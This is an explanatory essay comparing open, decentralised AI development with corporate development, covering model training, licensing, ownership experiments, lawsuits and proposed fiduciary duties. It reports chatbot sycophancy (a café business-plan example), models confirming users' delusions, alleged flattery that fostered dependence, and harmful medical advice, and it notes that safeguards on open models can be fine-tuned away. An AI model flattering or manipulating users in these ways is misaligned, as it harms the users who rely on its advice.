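# Does open, decentralised AI development serve users better than corporate development?

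## What the question asks and what "open" and "decentralised" mean

Open AI development is the practice of publishing some or all of what goes into an AI model, so that people outside the developer can run, study and change it. Decentralised AI development spreads the work of building a model, or the power to make decisions about it, among many parties. Supporters offer both as alternatives to corporate development, in which a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google builds a model at its own expense and sells access to it. They argue that a company will put profit ahead of its users' interests when the two conflict, and that published models and shared ownership would make AI serve its users better. Defenders of corporate development reply that paying customers already give companies a reason to treat users well, and that building strong, safe models takes the money and control that companies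 have. A third group wants governments, universities or non-profits to build the models.

The dispute is mostly about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of it concerns how people make these models and where they run them.

### Making and running a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. It contains layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand. INTELLECT-3, a mid-sized model that the American company Prime Intellect released in 2025, has 106 billion weights.

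The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and feed the rest through the model. At each step the model predicts the next fragment of a word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information and writes fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions on the internet often appear in lists.

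Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers usually begin with worked examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. People do the scoring when quality is a matter of judgement, but software can do it when there is a right answer. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes both steps. Many of the worked examples came from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Training one model on another's outputs is a shortcut called distillation. For reinforcement learning, the team gave its model about 21,000 mathematics problems and compared its final answers with the known ones. A second language model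 rechecked the answers that the simpler checker had marked wrong. The team also ran the model's computer programs against up to 15 tests per problem.

Post-training shapes most of how a model behaves towards users, including whether it flatters them, what it refuses, and how readily it admits a mistake. The people who pick the training examples and write the scoring rules decide what counts as a good answer, and much of the argument about ownership is about who those people should be.

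A finished model is a set of files, and people can use it in two ways. The first is through a hosted service, where the user's message travels to a data centre, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The company adds other software around the model, such as standing instructions, filters and web search. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that OpenAI built around several models, one of which was GPT-5. The company can keep records of what people type, cut off someone who abuses the service, and fix a flaw for everybody at once. It can also change the model's personality overnight or retire it. A model is closed if people can use it only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the customers don't receive the weights.

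Someone who downloads the weights has the complete model. They can run it on their own machine without sending their messages elsewhere, fine-tune it, and share the result. The developer cannot take the model back or secretly change it, and updates reach only those who choose to install them. The greatest loss is in safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. The developer can no longer monitor the model once it is downloaded, and a user can undo the other safeguards with more fine-tuning. The file is close to what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and non-payers cannot easily be kept out.

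In practice the line between the two is less sharp. At two bytes per weight, INTELLECT-3 takes up about 212 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some published models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. Many people therefore use published models through a host. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models online, all had weights that anyone could download. People who use a host give up the privacy of running a model at home, because the host receives their text. They can still leave if the host raises its prices or changes its terms, because another host can offer the same model.

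### Four properties that go under one name

Advocates usually use "open, decentralised AI" to mean four things at once, though each can exist without the others: published weights, an open development process, shared ownership and decentralised training.

A model is open-weight if its weights are published so that anyone can download it, whatever else its developer keeps secret. The licence terms vary. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped to build several such models, sorts the licences in the lecture *Open Language Models* into permissive ones, under which people may use, change and sell the model freely, and custom ones with conditions. DeepSeek's models have a permissive licence. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires hosting businesses above a threshold of $20 million to make a separate agreement, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 requires a security review above $10 billion. Courts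 have yet to test many of these conditions. Private users will never run into them, though the businesses that host models for those users might.

An open development process goes further and shows how the model was made. The developer of a fully open model publishes its weights, training data, code and methods, so that outsiders can trace a behaviour back to its origin or repeat the work. Nvidia, the chip company, goes partway by publishing much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Outsiders may also be able to watch a process without being able to join it. They could do both with BLOOM, which a large volunteer collaboration trained in 2022, but most fully open models since then have come from the staff of a single institute.

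The phrase "open-source AI" belongs somewhere between these two properties, and people use it loosely. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has drawn up a definition for AI as well. Under it, an AI system is open source if its terms leave everyone free to do four things:

- use the system for any purpose without asking permission;
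- study how it works and inspect its parts;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it with others, changed or unchanged.

Weights alone are not enough to make much use of the second and third freedoms, so the definition also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer must describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, and list where others can find or buy the rest. It does not have to publish every document, because sharing data can raise legal and ethical complications, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. This makes the standard a little looser than "fully open" and much stricter than "open-weight". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*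 (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data information the definition requires. By this test, most of what the press calls open-source AI is only open-weight.

Publishing weights or data gives users no say in what the developer does next. A dissatisfied user can take a copy and develop it separately, which is a form of exit and requires skill and computers. Shared ownership means that many users or contributors hold the rights to make decisions about a system and to receive its income. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk for the Open Source Initiative, Baack says that open projects rely on tools such as PyTorch, which came from Meta, and GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, and that this dependence lets large companies steer open work to their own benefit however transparent it is.

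The best-known attempts at shared ownership concern data. The Vana network hosts "data collectives" whose members pool their Reddit posts, sleep records or driving data. Winn, in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, reported in 2025 that contributors were to receive a share in any model in proportion to their data. However, nearly all the collectives listed in Vana's *Data Collectives* are datasets rather than working chatbots. Members of the Reddit collective vote on decisions, but their votes are counted by how much of a tradable digital token they hold, not by person. The tally on rDataDAO's *Approve Data License Sale to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)* is in millions of tokens. Vana has since replaced the term "user-owned" with "data portability".

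Decentralised training means training one model on machines in many places, often with many owners, connected over the internet. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect did this for the reinforcement-learning stage of a model with 32 billion weights. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and consumer graphics cards were enough. The contributors' machines did the heavy, repetitive work of writing practice answers, and validators checked mathematical fingerprints of that work to make sure nobody had swapped in a smaller model. Trusted central machines still updated the weights and sent out each new version.

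The table sets some real projects against the four properties.

| Project | Published weights | Open development process | Shared ownership | Decentralised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude, main models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | No | No | No | No |
| GLM (Z.ai, a Chinese company) | Yes | Mostly not: the training data stay private | No | No |
| OLMo (Ai2, an American non-profit) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
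| Apertus (Swiss public institutions) | Yes | Yes | No: public bodies decide | No |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | Yes | Yes, for the company's own stage of training | No | Partly |
| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | Yes | Yes, for the company's own stage of training | No | No |
| A Vana data collective | No model to publish | Not applicable | Yes, of a dataset | Not applicable |

Prime Intellect's two models are the clearest example of how openness and decentralisation differ. Seven months after training a model on strangers' machines, the company trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 chips, starting from a base model that Z.ai had pretrained. It again published the weights and training code, so INTELLECT-3 was open even though its training was not decentralised.

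A model can be developed outside a company without belonging to its users, as Apertus was. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists a team mainly from two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, along with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Swiss taxpayers have about as much direct say in the model as in how a university is run. Companies also release open weights. GLM is a corporate open-weight model, and OpenAI, whose main models are closed, published the weights of two smaller ones in 2025.

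No project in the table has all four properties. In March 2025 Vana and Flower Labs, a company that makes software for decentralised training, announced a model that would combine user-owned data with training on scattered machines, but such plans are still the exception. Nearly all measurements of "open AI" are of open-weight models, most of them from companies. If these models turn out to flatter their users less, or more, that is no reason to expect the same of a cooperative's model, since hardly any exist to test.

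### What it means to serve a user

"Alignment" is the usual word for how well an AI system's behaviour fits what the people around it want or need. For users, it covers several things, and a system can easily have some of them without the others.

Suppose a woman pastes her business plan for a café into a chatbot and asks it to tell her that the plan is brilliant. The plan depends on selling 900 cups of coffee a day in a village of 1,200 people, and she would fund it with her savings and a loan from her brother.

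She asks for praise. She would also enjoy it, and would probably give the answer a good rating and come back the next day. But it is in her interests, meaning what is good for her rather than what she asks for or enjoys at the moment, to hear about the 900 cups before she signs a lease. Her brother never uses the chatbot but could still lose his money. He is a third party, someone who is affected by the system's use but isn't a user.

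A chatbot that calls the plan brilliant does what she asked and pleases her, but it serves neither her interests nor her brother's. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A lecture on her foolishness would not serve her either. An answer that praised what was good in the plan and then did the sum about the coffee would probably serve her best, but an outsider can't be sure. She may already know about the 900 cups. Perhaps the lease is signed, the opening is tomorrow, and she needs courage tonight, in which case her request and her interests are the same. A chatbot cannot tell this from the text of a business plan, and a developer, whether a company or a community, that claims to know a user's interests better than she does can use that claim to excuse a good deal of meddling.

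Developers can measure some of these things much more easily than others. The conversation shows whether the model did what she asked, and a thumbs-up roughly records what she enjoyed. The effect on her interests shows only months later, in the café's accounts, and the brother has no way to rate the conversation. Training that relies on the easy measures will drift towards fulfilling requests and pleasing users, even if nobody intends it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns developers for related reasons not to focus on users' preferences or intentions alone. It treats alignment as a relation among the AI system, the user, the developer and society, and counts a system as misaligned when it unduly favours one of them to the detriment of another. The developer matters in the café example too, because a company that sells subscriptions gains something when she comes back tomorrow,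 however the café does.

The café also shows why "better for users" can be true in one sense and false in another. With an open-weight model on her own computer, the woman could fine-tune away its criticism, or have a friend turn it into a harsh accountant. Either way she gets more of what she asks for, but whether she is better off depends on which she picks. If she asks for a version of the plan that hides the 900 cups from her brother, the more compliant model does what she asks and harms him. She might have deceived him without AI, by writing that version herself. Researchers who study model releases account for this with the term "marginal risk", which means the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

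### The field in December 2026

The strongest models available to the public are closed. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index used for comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models, including GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Companies make most of the open models as well as the closed ones, though OLMo comes from a non-profit and Apertus from public institutions. Most people who choose an open model today are therefore still choosing a company's model, but one whose weights have been released.

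## The case for open, decentralised development

Four works together make most of the case for open, decentralised AI. In *User-Owned AI is NEAR*, Illia Polosukhin (2024) called for AI that belongs to its users. Polosukhin co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and later co-founded NEAR, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no one party controls it). In *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) proposed that volunteers build models, as they do Wikipedia. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argued that no single institution should decide which values AI carries. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations defended open-weight models in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

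Together, their arguments run as follows:

1. A company's AI serves whoever pays the company.
2. When a developer publishes a model, outsiders can find behaviour that harms users.
3. A developer cannot trap people who are able to run, alter or leave its model.
4. Owners who are also users will choose what serves users.
5. Many developers can fit many values, whereas one company imposes one set on everybody.

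Therefore, open and decentralised AI will serve its users better than AI that a company builds and keeps closed.

Feldman and colleagues come closest to holding all five premises. The letter's signatories argue mainly for the second and third, which are reasons to publish weights. Those reasons could be good ones even if shared ownership turned out badly.

### Who pays

According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, staff at an AI company measure and reward different things depending on whether users or advertisers pay for the service. If users pay, the company earns most by satisfying them just well enough that they keep paying. If advertisers pay, it earns more by improving the attention and influence it sells them, and users' results matter only because they keep people using the service. OpenAI now has both kinds of customer. In January 2026, it announced tests of labelled advertisements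 for Americans on its free and $8-a-month plans, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026).

Feldman and colleagues extend the complaint from advertising to profit in general, with OpenAI as their main example. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake, and by late 2024 Feldman and colleagues thought it was nearly certain to convert fully into a for-profit company. They also fear that once people depend on a chatbot to keep up at work, its maker could demand more of their data as a condition of using it and insert itself into their other dealings. If the chatbot helps someone design a house, for example, it could also find the builder, and its maker could take a cut and set the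 terms.

Polosukhin worries about assistants that act for their owners. In *A Positive Vision for the Future*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he describes one that orders food directly from farmers and predicts what its owner will want next. It would know a great deal about its owner and make decisions on the owner's behalf, so, he says, "It needs to be ours. It needs to be on our side". If the woman with the café lets an assistant buy her coffee beans, and a wholesaler pays the assistant's maker for each order, she may overpay for years without finding out.

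These claims differ in strength. CIPPIC allows that a company whose users pay has some reason to please them. Feldman and colleagues write that for-profit companies must put profit first "by definition", but a company can do that and still treat users well if good treatment sells. The claim worth testing is that a company's AI treats users worse when their interests conflict with the payer's.

### Looking inside, and leaving

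Outsiders can test a closed model by sending it questions. If they have the weights, they can also examine the numbers inside the model as it runs, repeat a test on an unchanged version, and retrain it to see which behaviours disappear. The letter's signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can find an open model's weaknesses and develop safeguards. They cite open-source software, where they believe transparency proved more secure than secrecy.

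The signatories are mostly concerned with security, and add that defenders against cyberattacks need strong models too. The same reasoning would apply to a model that flatters people or steers them towards a sponsor's products. But the comparison with software is looser than the signatories allow, because nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, line by line. This is one reason to want open training data too, as Feldman and colleagues do.

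One argument for open development is that users have more bargaining power when they can leave a provider. The signatories write that organisations want to know that no single provider can lock them in or take away what they have built. A hospital that had adapted an open-weight model to its work could take it to another host. That possibility gives hosts a reason to treat their customers well, which protects even those who never leave. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes the same point about the internet, where entrepreneurs could build products without "negotiating for permission" because no single company owned the foundations.

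To guard against loss, Feldman and colleagues add that every version would stay available to download under the egalitarian proposal, even after a newer one replaced it.

These freedoms are most useful to people with technical staff. The "customers" in the letter are organisations, and an ordinary person would get most of these freedoms indirectly, through competition among the hosts.

### Owners who are also users

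Being able to leave a system helps people who have no say in it, but shared ownership is meant to give them a say. A company's shareholders and users are mostly different people, so a decision can enrich the shareholders even if it harms the users. If the shareholders were also the users, they would suffer from their own bad decisions.

Polosukhin would arrange this with markets and cryptography. NEAR plans to train leading models in a decentralised way and guarantee contributors a share of the revenue. It has also experimented with AI delegates, programs that vote on behalf of the token holders who select them. Polosukhin hopes that everyone will eventually have an AI that votes on their behalf on every decision, including in national politics, because it would always be available and could reflect its owner's beliefs. This is somewhat circular, because people would need an AI that already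 served their interests before they could trust it to vote for AI that did.

Feldman and colleagues instead propose a model based on Wikipedia. Volunteers would add, label and check training data in open databases. Voluntary contributions would pay for the infrastructure and give creators some income. The community would set rules on misinformation, bias and harmful content, guided by principles such as neutrality and verifiability.

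Feldman and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A dataset that includes copyrighted work only with permission may never match the companies' datasets in size. Somebody has to decide what to include, and volunteers have their own biases. The job is also so large that they would need automated tools, which could introduce further biases. For computing power, Feldman and colleagues suggest borrowing idle machines or working with institutions that own large ones. They point to sahajBERT, a Bengali language model that 40 volunteers trained together, though it is far from a general-purpose assistant.

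Twitter's hashtag shows that users can sometimes shape a product they don't own. Users invented it, the company then built it into the product, and communities such as Black Twitter formed around it. Feldman and colleagues want technology that grows with its users' needs in this way, but Twitter was a company, so the example supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it.

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in rural New Zealand, is a better example. According to Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons*, it collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days, with the community's consent and without needing tokens. It used them to train its own model to help revive the Māori language, and wrote a licence to stop others from using the data against the community. The model is for the community whose members made the recordings, and an organisation from that community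 controls it.

A tradable token makes the overlap between owners and users harder to keep. Investors who never use a system can buy its tokens, which puts them in the same position as a company's shareholders. Even owners who do use the system may prefer a higher income to a better service.

### One set of values or many

Laukkonen and colleagues start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what a good life is, and that discussion does not reliably lead them to agree. A developer still has to choose how blunt a model should be, or how it should talk about family duty. If one institution makes these choices before anyone else can adapt the model, it creates what they call a "values chokepoint". They think a central body can help prevent harm but cannot decide what makes people's lives go well, because that knowledge is spread among the people themselves. They expect any attempt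 to decide this centrally to end in paternalism or authoritarianism.

Their alternative is "polycentric" governance, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. Developers would supply capable general models, and other organisations would add layers that set a model's manners and norms. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community might elect a council to decide how strict its AI should be. Members who disliked the result could copy the layer and change it. One technical design connects small models, each representing a community, to a large general one, so that communities can be added without retraining the large model.

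This argument is against a single set of values, and companies could accept it. Laukkonen and colleagues include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They expect most experiments to happen on open-weight models, but say closed models could also serve many communities if they had stronger tools for adaptation.

Governments, as well as companies, can be chokepoints. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values", so published Chinese models can carry one authority's values until somebody changes the weights.

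Other writers make a more political argument. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that a few private firms are writing rules for public life without citizens' input. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, compares centralised AI to revolutions that end in authoritarian rule, and concludes that developers must spread power from the start rather than rely on a promise to share it later.

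### Where the advocates part

The letter's signatories have fairly modest aims. They ask American policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying from closed models. The letter came out four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

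The first 25 signatories included hardware makers, software firms, venture funds and five developers that already published model weights, including Meta and Mistral. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list on Microsoft's copy of the letter includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Some signatories have a commercial interest, since wider use of open models could sell more of Nvidia's chips (Shepard, 2026, in *Fortune*). Anthropic is not on the list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about misuse in his reply but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

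The letter can hardly be a case against corporate AI, since OpenAI and Google are among its supporters. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wrote that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). When the signatories mention ownership, they mean that organisations should own the value they create with AI, not that users should own the models.

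The user-owned AI movement cares much more about ownership and privacy. Polosukhin founded the company NEAR AI to pursue user-owned AI. In a statement on the investor Raptor Group's *NEAR AI* page, the company says user-owned AI "means much more than open-source models or self-hosting" and promises private data, proof of which model ran, equal access for everyone, and AI that acts in its user's interests. NEAR AI runs models inside sealed hardware, where the chip processes a user's messages in an isolated environment that neither NEAR AI nor the machine's owner can look into. A cryptographic record lets software developers confirm which model and code ran. People could then use a host without trusting its promises about privacy.

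None of that requires published weights. The same approach can protect a developer's proprietary weights, according to TWIML AI's *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin* (2025). In February 2026, NEAR AI announced anonymous access to ChatGPT. Someone who uses ChatGPT this way gains privacy but is still using a closed model whose behaviour OpenAI chose. NEAR AI's description of user-owned AI emphasises control of one's data, credentials and identity. That control is valuable, but it is much easier to provide than a say in how a developer trains the model.

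### What would refute the premises

All five premises include claims that evidence could disprove, but two also include a claim that evidence cannot settle. One is that anyone with a copy of a model can keep it, which is true by the meaning of "copy". The other is that AI ought to fit many values, which is a moral question.

| Premise | The empirical claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI serves whoever pays | Users get worse treatment when their interests and the payer's diverge | Chatbots with different sources of income, including non-profit ones, treat users equally well |
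| 2. Outsiders can find harmful behaviour | Access to weights reveals harms that questioning a closed model would miss | Researchers with the weights find no more than researchers without them |
| 3. Developers cannot trap users | People can afford to switch or alter models, and hosts respond to the threat | Users stay with a host that treats them badly because moving is too hard or costly |
| 4. Owner-users choose well | The owners really are the users, and they vote for good service | Investors hold most of the votes, or owner-users choose income over quality |
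| 5. Many developers fit many values | More developers and adapters produce AI that suits more kinds of people | Their models behave much alike, or one company's customisable model suits people just as well |

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion holds only if the open or shared model is also good enough at its job. The woman with the café could part-own a model that never flatters her and takes no money from wholesalers, but she would still be worse off using it if it got the sum about the 900 cups wrong.

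## The case for corporate development

Defenders of corporate development argue that even if nobody at a company cares about its users, the company will usually find it profitable to treat them well, provided it has to win its customers and pay for the harm it does. They add that such a company has the money to make its models safe and, if it hosts them, the means to correct them.

### Customers and courts

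Suppose the café owner pays a monthly fee for her chatbot. If its advice keeps costing her money, she can switch to a competitor, and the company loses her future payments. That gives the company a reason to make the chatbot's advice useful as well as enjoyable. Business customers can put more pressure on the company because they can test rival models on their own work before signing a contract. If a bank and the café owner use the same model, she also gets any improvement the bank demands.

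For harms too serious to leave to customers' choices, the argument relies on the courts. American negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care in designing products, and product-liability law can make a manufacturer responsible for foreseeable harm from an unreasonably dangerous design, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* explains. Damages shift some of the user's loss to the company, and bad publicity adds to the company's loss.

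This pressure seems to have had some effect. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI after finding his conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, and seven more plaintiffs followed. According to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, OpenAI then refined its models and, after an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, set up a committee of eight experts on users' mental well-being. All of these changes came after Raine's death, and OpenAI might have made some of them anyway.

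The litigation has since grown. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but similar complaints on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting harmful products as safe, especially to parents. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of them, attributes the death of a 15-year-old to OpenAI's negligence. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medicine keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

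These are allegations, and in mid-October the states' claims were still pending in nine state courts, while many of the private cases were part of one coordinated proceeding in California. It is too early to know how much a harmful chatbot will cost its maker. The states' main charge also depends heavily on what OpenAI promised, so a company that promised less might be harder to sue on the same grounds.

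### Money and control

Safety work is expensive, and users rarely choose a chatbot because of it. Somebody has to pay people to test models, look for patterns of harm and retrain a model that behaves badly. A company with large revenues can afford this more easily than a group of volunteers can, though it isn't obliged to spend the money that way. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of never fulfilling a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research.

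A company's control over the model it hosts is a stronger advantage. Some harms build up so slowly that the user cannot see them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of someone prone to delusions who loses touch with reality over weeks as a chatbot keeps confirming what they already believe. Each answer may look reasonable to them. The company can look across many conversations and find the pattern, then retrain the model or withdraw it for everyone. A developer cannot do this for people who run its model at home.

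To provide this protection, a company has to watch its users closely for signs of delusion, and Lange acknowledges that this gives it more power over them. Some people may have chosen to run a model at home to avoid such surveillance.

Users harmed by a corporate chatbot can also sue the company that runs it. If a chatbot built on an open-weight model gives fatal medical advice, the original developer, the person who fine-tuned it and the host could each blame the others, and the fine-tuner may be anonymous. ChatGPT's users know that OpenAI is responsible for the service and has money to pay damages.

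Much of this advantage, however, comes from hosting the model rather than from keeping its weights secret. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also monitor it, change it and take it offline, and an injured customer knows who the host is. The advantage is greatest over models that users run themselves.

### Amodei on open weights

The release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, prompted the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. Dario Amodei of Anthropic became the letter's best-known critic, but he was not defending closed models in every case. Anthropic's refusal to sign led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

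Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never wanted a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition, but said it would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases".

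He most fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. Whether anyone publishes the weights does not affect that danger. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may carry more risk in these areas because the developer gives up so much control over the model.

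Amodei doubts the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. For example, he suggests that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years even if all went well.

He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing before release would show whether a particular open model is more dangerous, so nobody would have to assume it. He spoke well of proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

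In August Amodei added that courts and other institutions can also keep power from concentrating. He argued that open weights merely shift power towards whoever has the most computing capacity. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Amodei wants rules that constrain the leading companies and still leave room for open models.

Most of Amodei's argument concerns third parties, such as the victims of an attack. It gives an ordinary user little reason to expect better treatment from a closed chatbot, and his concession about customer control favours open development. His argument supports corporate development mainly by showing what a developer loses when it can no longer correct or withdraw a model. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from rules that open developers find harder to satisfy, but the tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic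 too.

### A duty of loyalty

A company can profit at its users' expense without selling a defective product, and customers and courts may both fail to notice. Lawyers and trustees face the same temptation, so the law imposes fiduciary duties on them, which require them to put the interests of the people they serve first. A law firm earns profits and its clients don't own it, but it may not enrich itself by betraying them. Similar duties for AI companies could give users some of the protection that shared ownership promises, without changing who owns the companies.

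An obvious question is why the maker of a chatbot should owe more than the maker of a kettle. Power over someone is not enough, Lange argues, because employers have that and are not fiduciaries. The difference is that the company designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user, and the user reasonably relies on it. He derives four duties, which would apply to the café owner's chatbot roughly as follows:

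- **Loyalty:** the company may not let its interest in keeping her subscribed shape the answers at her expense.
- **Care:** it must look for harms that she cannot detect herself, and act on what it finds.
- **Candour:** it must tell her what she needs to know to protect herself, and warn her before it makes important changes.
- **Good faith:** it may change the chatbot only for purposes consistent with what she reasonably expects from it.

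*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot about small-business loans. If the company behind the chatbot took money from payday lenders, the chatbot would have to tell the user so.

The duty of loyalty is strict, because a conflict of interest can breach it even if nobody suffers. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. A company would therefore have to remove the conflict if it could. If it couldn't, it would have to keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff who design the model's behaviour from those responsible for keeping customers, and by letting outsiders review the training. If that failed too, it would have to stop the activity. Lange expects the second step to be difficult, because a company may build its measures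 of engagement into the training that produces the chatbot's answers, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice. A company that took the duty seriously could therefore lose a source of revenue.

The need is greater when an AI agent acts on a user's behalf, as in the earlier example of the wholesaler who pays the assistant's maker for each order of coffee beans. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose rules in *Designing Loyalty* that would require the company to disclose the payment and bar it from steering the café owner to that wholesaler if this materially harmed her interests. They consider disclosure inadequate by itself because she may never see the beans that the assistant passed over. The company would also need her informed consent to use her purchase data for anything beyond her instructions, and her approval before certain high-stakes actions, for instance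 in finance. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that secret instructions from the company could also be disloyal if they conflict with the user's own.

An earlier proposal would have treated all digital platforms as fiduciaries. Critics saw a structural conflict in the platforms' business, doubted that anyone could enforce the duties at such a scale, and feared that the label would displace stronger measures. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer the objection about conflict by pointing to healthcare and finance, where duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. A duty to serve users' "best interests" could also encourage a company to overrule them. Erickson thinks a loyal chatbot could warn someone about vaping and still answer a question about vapes, but doesn't settle when it should refuse.

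No law appears to impose a general duty of loyalty on chatbot companies yet. Erickson wrote in May 2026 that fiduciary duty did not extend to conversational AI. An earlier proposal to impose such a duty on platforms "never took hold in law", according to Marks in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that courts are unlikely to create the duty by themselves, because under agency law the person represented is expected to control the agent directly, and users have no such control over an AI company. Legislators or regulators would have to create it.

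Some legislators are trying to make AI providers act in users' interests. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft would forbid agents to benefit themselves to the user's detriment and would require the care of an ordinarily prudent person, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), a bill that went to committee in May, is more specific. Providers would have to respond to emergencies, avoid influencing users against their best interests, and, for companion-like chatbots, prevent emotional dependence even if this reduces engagement. The bill would cover anyone above a modest size who provides a chatbot service, with exceptions for government and non-commercial research and education,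 so a company hosting open-weight models could owe users the same loyalty as OpenAI. It defines best interests as those "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention", which would not help a judge decide whether a user needed criticism or encouragement.

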